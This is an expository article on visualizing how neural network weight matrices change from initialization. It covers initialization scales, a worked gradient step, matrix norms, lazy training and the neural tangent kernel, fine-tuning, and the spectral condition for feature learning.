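# Visualizing how neural network weights change from initialization

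## Initial weights, trained weights and the difference between them

A neural network computes its output by passing numbers through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of adjustable values called weights. The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them in many small steps. To see what training did to a layer, a researcher can draw its weight matrix as a heatmap, a grid with one colored cell per weight. The heatmap often looks like television static, because training moved each weight by much less than the random value it started from. Subtracting the initial weights from the trained weights leaves only the changes that training made.

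### The weight matrix and its random start

Each output unit of a layer multiplies every input by a separate weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The results, called activations, are the inputs of the next layer. The weights form a grid with one row per output and one column per input, as *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm* (Alasmary, 2026) explains. The paper's example network recognizes handwritten Arabic digits in images of 8 by 8 pixels. Its first weight matrix has 32 rows, one for each unit of the first hidden layer (a layer between the network's input and its final output), and 64 columns, one for each pixel. The library PyTorch stores weights in the same arrangement. Some published heatmaps use the transpose, so readers need the axis labels to tell whether a horizontal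 stripe belongs to one output or one input.

The initial weights are random because identical units would receive identical updates and stay identical. *Weight Initialization and Variance Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (Han, 2025) shows how to calculate their scale. Suppose the weights are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². The variances of the products of weights and inputs add up, so a sum over n inputs has n·σ² times the variance of a single input. To keep signals from growing or fading from layer to layer, n·σ² must be about one, so the weight variance should be about 1/n. ReLU removes roughly half of the signal, so layers that use it often start with a variance of 2/n.

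LibreTexts' *Weight initialization*, a textbook chapter by Michael Nielsen, calculates how the size of the initial weights affects a unit with 1,000 inputs, half of them equal to one and half to zero, plus a random constant (the bias) with variance one. The unit's sum has a standard deviation of about 22.4 if the weights have variance one, and 1.22 if they have variance 1/1,000. The larger value is enough to push a unit with an S-shaped response onto the flat part of its curve, where small changes to the weights have almost no effect. On a digit-classification task, the smaller initial weights raised accuracy after the first pass through the data from under 87 percent to almost 93 percent, though the final accuracy was nearly the same.

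Initial weights don't always follow the 1/n rule for variance. PyTorch's default draws each weight uniformly from the range between −1/√n and 1/√n, which gives a variance of 1/(3n). *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) retrains the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from random weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, or about 0.004 for some matrices. The network is 768 channels wide, so the 1/n rule would have given a standard deviation of 0.036. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), which describes a more recent family of language models, uses a variance of exactly one over the width for the matrices that turn words into vectors and back.

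Random initializations all look much the same in a heatmap. If red stands for positive weights, blue for negative ones and white for zero, an untrained matrix is a fine speckle in which each cell is unrelated to its neighbors. *Sinusoidal Initialization, Time for a New Start* (2025) proposes filling each row with a sine wave instead of random numbers, and its heatmap of an untrained matrix shows regular ripples. Visible structure in a trained matrix may therefore come from its initialization rather than from training.

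Researchers mostly look at weights directly in settings that make it easy. According to *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata, Goh et al., 2021), pictures of the first layer of vision models are common because those weights connect to the red, green and blue channels of an image, while pictures of hidden layers are rare. Heatmaps also make near-copies easy to spot. *Generative Modeling of Weights* (2025), which examines AI systems that generate the weights of other networks, places heatmaps of the generated weights beside the most similar networks in the training data, and almost every generated network has a close match. A small systematic change is harder to see under noise. *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks* (2019) compared five training runs of each model to avoid mistaking a difference in random starts for a difference between models. The clearest contrast it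 found was a band of larger weights in rows 2 to 10 of one matrix. Subtracting the initial weights from the trained weights deals with the noise more directly and needs only one run.

### The weight change and its reference

The weight change, ΔW, is the later weights minus earlier reference weights, entry by entry. For a network trained from scratch, the reference is usually the initialization, W0. For a fine-tuned network, which has been trained further for a narrower purpose, it is usually the pretrained checkpoint, the saved weights from which fine-tuning began. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* covers both cases, training GPT-2 from random weights and adapting an existing model, Qwen3-0.6B, to clinical use.

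Subtracting the original random weights from a fine-tuned model's weights gives the combined change from pretraining and fine-tuning, while subtracting the pretrained weights gives only the change from fine-tuning. The reference must also be the actual starting matrix. Subtracting a fresh random draw of the same scale leaves the old noise in place and adds new noise, which makes the spread of the noise about 1.4 times as large.

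### One training step, worked by hand

Training usually uses gradient descent. For each weight, the program computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the network's error (its loss) would change if that weight rose slightly. The program then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, η, controls the size of this step.

For one training example the gradient has a simple form, which Alasmary derives entry by entry. Take the weight that connects input k to output j. It affects the loss only through the sum at output j, and raising the weight by one unit raises that sum by the activation at input k. Its gradient is therefore δⱼ·aₖ, where aₖ is that activation and δⱼ, the error signal, is the rate at which the loss changes with the sum at output j. Doing this for all weights at once gives a matrix in which every entry is one element of δ times one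 element of a. This is the outer product of the two vectors, and the step is

ΔW = −η · δ · aᵀ

where aᵀ is the list of activations laid out as a row.

As an example, a layer has three inputs and three outputs. Its random initial weights, shown below, have a variance of about one third, in line with the rule. The activations are a = (0, 3, 4), the error signals are δ = (2, −1, 2), and the learning rate is 0.01.

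```
        W0                       ΔW                    W0 + ΔW
 0.50  -0.80   0.30      0.00  -0.06  -0.08      0.50  -0.86   0.22
-0.20   0.60   0.90      0.00   0.03   0.04     -0.20   0.63   0.94
-0.70  -0.10   0.40      0.00  -0.06  -0.08     -0.70  -0.16   0.32
```

The middle matrix has a plaid pattern. Its first column is blank because the first input was zero, and its third column is a scaled-up copy of the second. Its middle row has the opposite sign from the other two and half their magnitude. An outer product always produces this kind of pattern, because every row is a multiple of the activations and every column is a multiple of the error signals. The pattern isn't visible in the matrix on the right. On a color scale from −1 to 1, the largest change covers 4 percent of the range, so a reader comparing heatmaps of the first and last matrices would probably think they were the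 same.

Real training steps combine many examples. Alasmary's network uses batches of 128, so each step is an average of 128 outer products, and one pass through the 60,000 training images takes 469 steps. The stripes blur quickly. Suppose a second example, with activations (4, 0, 0) and error signals (2, 2, −1), adds its own step to the first:

```
-0.08  -0.06  -0.08
-0.08   0.03   0.04
 0.04  -0.06  -0.08
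```

The blank column has filled in and the rows are no longer multiples of one another. This matrix is still the sum of just two outer products, but that is hard to see from its entries.

### Measuring the change

The Frobenius norm measures the total size of a matrix as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is 1.69 for the random initial weights and 0.15, or about 9 percent as much, for the change from the first example. A heatmap is closely related to this norm because both treat the matrix as a collection of separate entries.

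The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can multiply a vector's length. The input (0, 3, 4) has length 5, and multiplying it by the change gives (−0.5, 0.25, −0.5), which has length 0.75. No input gives a larger factor than this one, so the spectral norm of the change is 0.75/5 = 0.15. The input (1, 0, 0) gives zero. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) note in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* that the Frobenius and spectral norms of a single outer product are always equal.

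The two measures differ in matrices with more than one direction. The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of outer products, called its singular directions. Each one pairs a pattern over the inputs with a pattern over the outputs, and a singular value gives its strength. The input patterns are at right angles to one another, as are the output patterns, so the pieces do not overlap. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, and the square root of the sum of the squared singular values is the Frobenius norm.

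| Matrix | Singular values | Spectral norm | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, W0 | 1.28, 0.89, 0.64 | 1.28 | 1.69 |
| Change from one example | 0.15, 0, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Change from both examples | 0.15, 0.12, 0 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The change from one example has a single singular direction, and its input pattern is (0, 0.6, 0.8), the activations scaled to length one. Yang and colleagues point out that this holds for any step on a single example. Decomposing the combined change recovers both examples, even though the stripes are no longer visible. The examples separate cleanly because their activations are at right angles to each other, as are their error signals. If the examples overlapped, the singular directions would be mixtures of the two.

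A random matrix spreads its size over all its directions, while an outer product concentrates it in one, and this difference grows with the size of the matrix. A 1,000 by 1,000 random matrix whose entries have variance 1/1,000 has a Frobenius norm of about 32, but its spectral norm is only about 2, by the approximation that Yang and colleagues quote for random matrices. A change concentrated in one direction could therefore match the initial matrix in spectral norm even though its entries were far too small to see in a heatmap.

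### Two demonstrations

The example above covers a single training step. Two tutorials have plotted how the weights change over a whole training run, and in both, whether the change is visible depends on the network's width, the number of units in each hidden layer.

Dwaraknath (2019), in *Understanding the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained small ReLU networks to fit a toy dataset, which has two points in the post's illustrations. Each network had one input, one output and two hidden layers of equal width, and its initial weights had a variance of one over the number of inputs. The post animates the matrix of weights between the hidden layers during training at widths 10, 100 and 1,000. At width 10, some of the matrix's 100 cells visibly change color if you look closely. At the two larger widths, the animations look like still images, though Dwaraknath notes that they are not. The networks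 were still learning, and the post plots their loss next to the relative change in the norm of all their weights. With the learning rate and other settings held constant, this relative change was smaller in wider networks.

An animation of this kind shows the problem but not the change itself. The research institute RBC Borealis added the missing picture in a later tutorial, with a figure that credits Dwaraknath as its inspiration. The networks have the same shape, and they fit ten data pairs drawn at random. The figure has nine panels, three for each of the widths 10, 50 and 1,000. The first panel for each width shows the matrix between the hidden layers before training, the second shows the same matrix after training, and the third shows the second minus the first. At width 10 training visibly altered the matrix. At width 1,000 the before and after panels are almost identical, and the individual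 entries of the change are tiny. (How much structure a reader can make out in such a panel depends on its color range.)

RBC Borealis also measured the Frobenius norms of the matrices. The norm of the starting weights grows with width because there are more weights, while the norm of the change stays roughly constant, so the ratio of the change to the starting weights falls. In this experiment, the starting norm is close to the width because the weights start with variance one, and a separate factor in the network keeps the signals in range. If the norm of the change is constant, going from width 10 to width 1,000 makes the typical change in a single weight about a hundred times smaller, while the typical starting weight stays the same size. The tutorial's informal explanation is that a wide network can fit the data by changing each weight less, because more weights contribute.

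Both demonstrations use tiny datasets and networks with a single input, so their results may not hold for every large network. Han trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model from random weights and tracked the standard deviation of the weights in its attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text. The standard deviation rose sharply in the lower layers within the first few thousand steps and grew more slowly in the higher layers. By the end, a small fraction of large weights stood out among many that were close to zero. The sharp rise means that the change in the lower layers was no longer negligible compared with the starting values, so a heatmap of those layers may well show something besides the initialization. However, Han did not subtract the starting weights, so the experiment does not show how much of the original noise remained.

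## Lazy training and why wide networks barely move

At large widths, the networks in both demonstrations fitted their data even though their weights hardly moved. Researchers call this lazy training. The network stays close to a linear approximation around its starting weights, and its internal features hardly change. A short calculation shows why width has this effect and what the change matrix of a lazy network contains.

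### One hidden layer

RBC Borealis works through a very small case and credits the argument to Du (2019). The network has one input x, one output and D hidden units:

```
f(x) = (1/√D) · Σⱼ sⱼ · g(wⱼ·x)
```

Here g is the activation function. Only the weights wⱼ are trained, and they start as random numbers with variance one. Each output weight sⱼ is fixed at a random sign, +1 or −1. The factor 1/√D keeps the output in range.

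The loss is half the sum of the squared errors over the training pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ). Its gradient for a single weight is

```
∂L/∂wⱼ = (1/√D) · sⱼ · Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) · g′(wⱼ·xᵢ) · xᵢ
```

where g′ is the slope of the activation function. Apart from the factor 1/√D, nothing in this expression depends on the width in a way that matters. The errors shrink during training, the inputs stay the same, and the slope has a maximum. Each step therefore moves a weight by at most order 1/√D. The total movement has the same order if the errors die away fast enough for their sum over all steps to stay finite, which happens when every step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining error.

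Suppose there is one training example with input 1, the activation function is ReLU, and the output has to rise by 1. About half of the units have positive weights and are active. Each active weight moves by the same amount m, up or down according to the unit's sign sⱼ, so that every movement raises the output. The total rise is (D/2)·m/√D, so m must be 2/√D. That is 0.2 at width 100 and 0.02 at width 10,000, while a typical starting weight is about 1 at both widths. If we ignore the few units that cross zero, the norm of the change is about 1.4 at both widths, but the norm of the starting weights is about 10 at width 100 and 100 at width 10,000.

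The contributions of the starting weights to the output have random signs and mostly cancel. The contributions of the changes all have the same sign, so many tiny changes can together affect the output as much as the starting weights do.

### The matrix between two hidden layers

The network that RBC Borealis plotted multiplies the output of each of its two hidden layers by 1/√D. A weight in the D by D matrix between these layers affects the network's output only through both factors, so its gradient has order 1/√D · 1/√D = 1/D, as does its movement.

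| | Input weights, one hidden layer | Matrix between two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | D | D² |
| Typical starting weight | 1 | 1 |
| Typical change in a weight | 1/√D | 1/D |
| Norm of the starting weights | √D | D |
| Norm of the change | constant | constant |
| Ratio of the two norms | 1/√D | 1/D |

Each norm in the table is roughly the typical entry times the square root of the number of entries. For the change in weights, the width cancels out of this product, which explains the constant norm that RBC Borealis measured.

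The change is also small by the spectral norm, though by a narrower margin. The spectral norm of the starting matrix is about 2√D, while that of the change can't exceed its Frobenius norm, which is constant. The ratio therefore falls as 1/√D. The sums entering the second hidden layer show the same thing: they have a typical size of √D at the start, and training shifts them by an amount of order one. In a very wide network of this kind, each hidden unit responds to its inputs almost exactly as it did before training. (Other choices of scale let wide networks learn features, as the next section explains.)

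### The linear approximation and the tangent kernel

If the weights barely move, a first-order approximation can replace the network:

```
f(x, w) ≈ f(x, w₀) + ∇f(x, w₀) · (w − w₀)
```

Here w is the vector of all the network's weights, w₀ is its value at initialization, and ∇f is the gradient of the output, rather than the loss, with respect to the weights. The approximation is linear in the weights but can still be nonlinear in the input x.

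It makes the effect of a training step easy to calculate. A step on an example x′ with output error e changes the weights by −η·e·∇f(x′, w₀). The output for another input x then changes by −η·e·K(x, x′), where

```
K(x, x′) = ∇f(x, w₀) · ∇f(x′, w₀)
```

This dot product is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. It measures how strongly training on one input affects the output for another. In the worked example, K(1, 1) is about 1/2, so each step removes a fraction η/2 of the remaining error. The small network's kernel is an average over its D hidden units, and when D is large, this average hardly depends on the particular random weights.

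In a lazy network the kernel also stays nearly constant during training. The outputs then follow the equations of linear regression, which have an exact solution, so a researcher can calculate the result of training from the starting weights and the data alone.

### When the approximation holds

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, give a test for whether training will be lazy. *Understanding the Neural Tangent Kernel* derives it informally. To remove an output error of size E, the weights must travel a distance of about E divided by the norm of the gradient. Along the way the gradient changes by about that distance times the norm of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The linear approximation is good if this change is small compared with the gradient itself:

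```
κ = E · ‖Hessian‖ / ‖gradient‖²,  which must be much smaller than 1
```

For the small network with a smooth activation function, the gradient norm stays about constant as the width grows. The Hessian is diagonal because each term in the output contains only one trained weight, and each diagonal entry contains a factor of 1/√D. So κ falls as 1/√D. *Understanding the Neural Tangent Kernel* analyzes a version in which the output weights also train and start with variance 1/D. There the gradient norm grows as √D, the Hessian norm stays constant, and κ falls as 1/D. The exponent depends on where the scale factors are placed, but wide networks pass the test in both cases.

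With squared error, a small κ is enough to make training lazy, but Chizat and colleagues point out that training can also be lazy when κ is large.

### Output scale rather than width

Width doesn't appear in the formula for κ, and Chizat and colleagues argue that it isn't the underlying cause of lazy training. Multiplying the output of any smooth model by a factor α also multiplies its gradient and Hessian by α. The formula divides by the square of the gradient norm, so κ falls as 1/α if the initial error doesn't grow too. Setting the initial output to zero, for instance by subtracting a frozen copy of the untrained model, keeps that error from growing. Chizat and colleagues prove that, over a fixed training time, the weights then move by order 1/α and their path differs from that of the linearized model by order 1/α². The result isn't limited to neural networks, and *Understanding the Neural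 Tangent Kernel* illustrates it with a model that has a single weight.

If the output factor in the worked example is 1/D instead of 1/√D, moving each active weight by m raises the output by (D/2)·m/D = m/2, so each must move by 2, whatever the width. This is more than a typical starting weight, and the change would be obvious in a heatmap even for a network with a million units. Chizat and colleagues find that networks with one hidden layer become lazy at large width if the output factor shrinks more slowly than 1/D. At exactly 1/D, the weights keep moving in the large-width limit.

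Larger initial weights also make training lazier. Doubling every weight in a ReLU network with two layers of weights and no biases multiplies its output by four, which has the same effect as setting α to 4. Chizat and colleagues trained such networks on data generated by a small network with three hidden units. The hidden weights turned toward the directions of those three units when the initial weights were small, but when they were large, the weights moved only slightly before the network fitted the training data almost perfectly, and they did not line up with the three directions. In a version with 100 inputs, the error on new data rose with the initial scale until it leveled off at the error of the linearized model.

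A trained weight matrix that looks like its initialization may therefore come from a network of modest width with a large output scale or large initial weights. Someone comparing heatmaps of two networks needs to know these settings as well as the widths.

### What the change contains

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, derive an exact formula for the weight change in a linearized network trained with squared error. It is a weighted sum, over the training examples, of gradients taken at the starting weights. For a single weight matrix in a network with one output, the sum is

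```
ΔW = Σᵢ cᵢ · bᵢ · aᵢᵀ
```

The vector aᵢ holds the activations that example i sends into the layer, and bᵢ holds the sensitivity of the network's output to each of the layer's sums. Both are computed from the untrained network. Training determines only the coefficients cᵢ, one number per example. Under plain gradient descent, cᵢ is −η times the sum of the errors on example i over all steps. In the worked example, these errors add up to the single coefficient 2 in m = 2/√D.

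In this formula, each training example adds one outer product to the weight change, so the change can't have more singular directions than there are training examples. RBC Borealis trained on ten data pairs, so in the lazy limit the change in its 1,000 by 1,000 matrix would have at most ten singular directions.

The formula also affects how to interpret patterns in the heatmap. In the first layer, aᵢ is the input itself. If the inputs are images and the activation function is ReLU, the row of ΔW for a hidden unit is a weighted sum of the training images that activated that unit before training. Plotted as an image, this row could look like a blurred digit or face. But in a lazy network, the unit's total weights are still almost entirely the random initial ones, and it still responds to nearly the same inputs as before training, so it has not become a detector for that digit or face.

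In deeper layers, aᵢ is a set of random features of the input, because the layers that produce it still have essentially random weights. The stripes in the heatmap of ΔW reflect the features those layers computed from the training data. Lee and colleagues describe the whole linearized network as a random features method, in which training only finds the best way to combine features set at initialization. As the width grows, the changes in individual weights and hidden activations shrink toward zero, while the output still changes by a finite amount.

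### Measurements at different widths

Lee and colleagues tested these predictions on networks with three hidden ReLU layers, using 128 images of handwritten digits. They trained each network for 131,072 steps and divided the Frobenius norm of the weight change by that of the starting weights. This ratio fell as 1/√width in the input and output layers and as 1/width in the matrices between hidden layers, in agreement with the table above. The change in the kernel fell almost as fast as 1/width.

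They also proved that if the learning rate is below a threshold set by the kernel, the total movement of all the weights stays bounded throughout training, however wide the network is. In another experiment, they trained a network with five hidden layers of width 2,048 on 256 photographs, and the linear formula closely predicted the paths of individual weights throughout training.

In a larger experiment, a convolutional network with 1,024 channels, trained on all 50,000 photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set, also behaved much like its linearized version. Lee and colleagues suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks might be in this regime, but that some layers of modern networks might not be. Their experiments used small learning rates, and the approximation got worse as the dataset grew.

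### Practical networks leave the lazy regime

At about the same time, however, Chizat and colleagues concluded that lazy training was unlikely to explain the success of neural networks on difficult tasks. When they rescaled standard convolutional networks to make them lazy, accuracy fell to no better than that of some classical linear methods. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), an overview of the theory, also notes that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit, and that a kernel that adapts to the task can reduce the amount of data a network needs.

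Researchers can check this directly by computing the tangent kernel at different points in training. *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this for two standard image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10. It compared kernels by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if one kernel is a scaled copy of the other. The kernel changed a great deal in roughly the first 2,000 steps, then kept changing but stayed within a narrow region.

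An earlier hypothesis held that training becomes lazy after the early phase. To test it, Zhou and colleagues trained a network normally up to some step, froze the kernel by switching to the linearized model, and continued training to step 10,000. Test accuracy was generally higher the later they switched, even well after step 2,000, so the kernel's later movement was useful even though it was small. In LeNet, a small network trained on handwritten digits, the kernel kept evolving with no clear break, so the two-phase pattern isn't universal.

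The learning rate strongly affects how the kernel moves. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained networks from the same initialization to about the same loss at several learning rates. They measured how well each kernel aligned with the training targets, meaning how much of its size lay in the direction of the correct answers. Larger learning rates produced better alignment in both a fully connected network and a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

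In ordinary training, the largest eigenvalue of the kernel tends to rise to about 2/η, where the steps become unstable, and then oscillate around that value. Jiang and colleagues found that most of the gain in alignment came in jumps, usually while this eigenvalue was falling and the loss surface was becoming less sharply curved. In one such period, the fully connected network gained 0.029 in alignment over six steps, then lost 0.021 over the next fifteen as the curvature rose again. These changes could not happen with a fixed kernel, and they occur at learning rates too large for the theorem by Lee and colleagues to apply.

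For networks trained from scratch with ordinary settings, ΔW may reflect more than the data seen through random features. The lazy formula is a useful comparison because it shows how much structure a change matrix can have when no features have formed.

### Is fine-tuning lazy around the pretrained weights?

The linear approximation doesn't require the starting weights to be random. Fine-tuning starts from a network that already works fairly well, so the initial output error may be small, which would make κ small.

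Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters that fills in missing words. They defined kernel behavior as the output changing according to the linear approximation while the gradients stay about the same as before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the model on 14 language tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. A prompt turned each task into filling in a blank, such as choosing between "great" and "terrible" after a film review.

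Eight of the 14 tasks consistently showed kernel behavior. On one sentiment task with 16 examples per label, the fixed kernel reached 88.3 percent accuracy and fine-tuning reached 89.0 percent. On a task that sorts questions by type, the kernel reached 56.0 percent and fine-tuning 80.3 percent. The prompt for that task was only a colon, and Malladi and colleagues suggest that it gave the model too little information about the task, so fine-tuning had to change the model more. Their theory predicts lazy fine-tuning when the prompt makes the new task a special case of what the model learned in pretraining.

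The thresholds behind the count of eight were generous, and Malladi and colleagues say they chose them by hand. The linearized model had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The kernel could change by a relative distance of up to 2, so a kernel whose entries had doubled would still qualify.

In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tracked the kernels of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which have about eight billion parameters each, while training them to judge the sentiment of financial text. They used LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix and trains a small low-rank addition to it. The kernels changed in size, but their cosine similarity to the starting kernel stayed above 0.99. They take this to mean that fine-tuning mainly amplifies existing feature directions rather than creating new ones.

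Wang and colleagues prove an error bound under which even a cosine of 0.99 allows training to depart from fixed-kernel training by up to about 14 percent at each step, relative to the norm of the original kernel.

*Where You Backpropagate Matters* (Kowsher and Chen, 2026), the most recent test, examined the hidden states of LLaMA-3-8B, which are its internal activations at each position in a text. It compared a kernel built from these states before and after fine-tuning, which shows more directly whether the features moved. The kernels' similarity before and after was between 0.95 and 0.99 on a set of yes-or-no questions and between 0.92 and 0.97 on harder science questions. On the science questions, almost all of the change came in the first of four passes through the data. The weights moved by about 1 percent or less, but Kowsher and Chen call this only indirect evidence, since a small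 movement can still rotate the kernel.

They conclude that the linear approximation is a useful but inexact description of fine-tuning. The experiment's design supports that caution, because the kernel comparisons come from runs that sent gradients through only 100 positions in each text and so don't directly cover ordinary fine-tuning. Kowsher and Chen also found that a few directions dominate the kernels of these models, so cosine similarity mostly reflects those directions and could miss a large relative change in a weaker one.

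*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that, under a list of assumptions, sufficiently wide fully connected networks stay near their linearization when fine-tuned from pretrained weights. Theory alone doesn't settle whether real models do the same. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) instead enforced closeness to the linearization by penalizing distance from the pretrained weights. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA and compared its outputs with those of the linearized model.

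On a sentiment task, the strongest penalty cut the distance the weights moved from 2.52 to 0.29 and the gap between the two models' outputs from 2.79 to 1.71. Accuracy fell from 91.6 to 89.3 percent, though moderate penalties lowered it little or not at all. The weakest penalty reduced the movement to 1.59, but the gap grew to 3.40. Less movement did not reliably mean more linear training, so the norm of ΔW alone is not enough to establish that fine-tuning was lazy.

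When fine-tuning is close to lazy, ΔW is again a weighted sum of gradients, now taken at the pretrained weights. The activations in this sum come from features learned during pretraining, so a stripe in the heatmap may correspond to a meaningful feature that fine-tuning did not create.

The optimizer also affects the heatmap. Most fine-tuning uses Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. Malladi and colleagues note that early in training, Adam behaves much as if it used only the sign of each gradient entry. Every weight with a nonzero gradient then moves by about the same amount per step, so a cell's brightness depends more on how consistently its gradient kept the same sign than on the gradient's size.

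## How features can be learned while single weights barely change

A lazy network's heatmap looks the same before and after training, but so can the heatmap of a network that has learned features. A wide layer's response to its inputs can change a lot while each weight moves by only a small fraction of its starting value. This happens when the small movements share a pattern that matches the inputs, so their effects add up instead of canceling.

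### Entry size and spectral norm

Yang and colleagues use the stable rank to compare a layer's initial matrix with a training update that has the same spectral norm. The stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, and it is low when a few directions account for most of a matrix's size. It equals 1 for a single outer product and about 250 for the 1,000 by 1,000 random matrix described earlier.

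The table shows how the sizes depend on n, the width of the hidden layers, leaving out constant factors.

| Matrix | Stable rank | Spectral norm | Frobenius norm | Typical entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between hidden layers (n by n), initial | n | 1 | √n | 1/√n |
| Between hidden layers, update | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/n |
| Output layer (1 by n), initial | 1 | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Output layer, update | 1 | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/n |

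The Frobenius norm is the spectral norm times the square root of the stable rank, and the typical entry size is the Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the number of entries. Between hidden layers, the update's entries are therefore smaller than the initial entries by a factor of √n, which is about 32 at width 1,000 and 100 at width 10,000, even though the two matrices have the same spectral norm. Yang and colleagues conclude that the common claim that weights in wide networks hardly move holds for individual entries but not for the spectral norm.

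The gap varies by layer. In the output layer, the update and the initial weights have entries of the same order, so a heatmap can show the change. This assumes initial output weights of order 1/n, which is smaller than the usual 1/√n. In the input layer, the general formula from Yang and colleagues implies that the update's entries are smaller than the initial weights by a factor of the square root of the number of inputs or of the layer's width, whichever is less, so the gap stops growing once the width exceeds the number of inputs. A heatmap is most likely to mislead for the matrices between wide hidden layers.

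### How small changes add up

For example, a layer might have 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, with initial weights whose standard deviation is 0.0316 (a variance of 1/1,000). Training adds one outer product with a spectral norm of 3. For simplicity, its input and output patterns each consist of values with equal magnitude and mixed signs. Each weight then changes by +0.003 or −0.003, about a tenth of a typical initial weight. The standard deviation of the weights rises from 0.0316 to 0.0318, too little to notice in a heatmap.

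Suppose the layer receives an input of 1,000 values, each +1 or −1. The initial weights contribute 1,000 terms to each output, with a typical size of 0.032 and unrelated signs. These terms mostly cancel, so their sum has a typical size of 0.032·√1000, or about 1. If the signs of the input match the input pattern of the change, the 1,000 terms that the change adds to an output all have the same sign and sum to 0.003·1000 = 3 in size, about three times the typical contribution of the initial weights.

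If the signs of the input are unrelated to the pattern, the terms from the change also mostly cancel, adding only about 0.1. But an input that agrees with the pattern in only two thirds of its positions still shifts every output by about 1, as much as the initial weights contribute.

Gradient descent automatically matches weight changes to activations, because the input pattern of each example's update is that example's own activations. Examples with similar activations and similar error signals produce similar updates, which reinforce one another.

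### The spectral condition

Yang and colleagues define feature learning to mean that, at every width, a typical hidden activation is of order one and training changes it by an amount of order one. This definition is minimal because hidden units need their activations to change in order to learn an interpretable feature, but that change doesn't guarantee interpretability.

To meet this definition, Yang and colleagues propose a condition on the spectral norms of each weight matrix and each update:

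```
‖W‖  ∝ √(n_out / n_in)
‖ΔW‖ ∝ √(n_out / n_in)
```

Here n_in and n_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs of the layer, and the constants of proportionality don't depend on width. For a square matrix, both norms should stay constant as the network gets wider.

The condition limits how large activations can get, because a matrix can't multiply the length of a vector by more than its spectral norm. The activations must also not be much smaller than this limit. The initial weights meet this requirement because a square random matrix stretches almost any given input by about half its spectral norm. An update computed from one example stretches that example's activations by the update's full spectral norm. Changes in earlier layers also alter the layer's input, and Yang and colleagues assume that these changes don't exactly cancel the update's effect.

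The condition provably gives the largest scaling that works. If any spectral norm grows faster with width, training blows up in wide enough networks.

A batch update averages many outer products, so its stable rank can be high, which would undermine the argument. Yang and colleagues tested this by measuring single gradient steps in networks of width 300 on CIFAR-10 photographs. The stable rank of the update stayed below 10 out of a possible 300, even for large batches, and the update's alignment with the incoming activations did not fall much.

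*Extending μP* (2026) uses the same condition to derive scaling rules for different optimizers. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) applies it to both the weights and the updates of large language models. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) extends it to networks that get deeper as well as wider. These networks consist of residual blocks, groups of layers whose output the network adds to their input. In a network with L blocks of two layers each, the product of the initial norms of each block's two weight matrices should shrink as 1/L.

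### Two parametrizations compared

A parametrization is a rule that sets each layer's initial scale and learning rate according to the width of the network. The neural tangent parametrization makes a network lazy at large width. The maximal update parametrization, often written μP, satisfies the spectral condition and keeps features changing. Yang and colleagues trained networks with both, using these settings:

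| Setting | Neural tangent | Maximal update |
|---|---|---|
| Initial standard deviation, matrix between hidden layers | √(2/n) | √(2/n) |
| Initial standard deviation, output layer | √(2/n) | √2/n |
| Learning rate, matrix between hidden layers | 0.1/n | 0.1 |
| Learning rate, output layer | 0.1/n | 0.1/n |

The matrix between the hidden layers has the same initial distribution in both cases. But its gradient passes backward through the output weights, which are √n times larger in the neural tangent network, so the gradient is also √n times larger. The learning rate is n times smaller, which makes the update √n times smaller.

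Each network had three layers of weights with ReLU activations, and the hidden widths ranged from 16 to 4,096. Yang and colleagues trained the networks to tell airplanes from automobiles in 200 CIFAR-10 photographs, using all 200 in each of 10,000 steps. By the end, the average loss was below 0.01 at every width. They then compared the second hidden layer, and the weight matrix leading into it, with their initial states.

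| Relative change from start to end | Neural tangent | Maximal update |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of the second hidden layer | falls as 1/√n | roughly constant |
| Weight matrix, spectral norm | falls as 1/√n | roughly constant |
| Weight matrix, Frobenius norm (predicted) | falls as 1/n | falls as 1/√n |

The slopes in the last row follow from the sizes in the earlier table. Yang and colleagues say their measurements agreed very clearly with the predicted power laws. Lee and colleagues had also measured a slope of 1/n for matrices between hidden layers in their lazy networks.

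As width grows from 16 to 4,096, the predicted relative change in Frobenius norm falls by a factor of 16 under the maximal update parametrization and 256 under the neural tangent parametrization. At large widths, the heatmaps of both networks would look static, so they wouldn't show that only the maximal update network had learned features.

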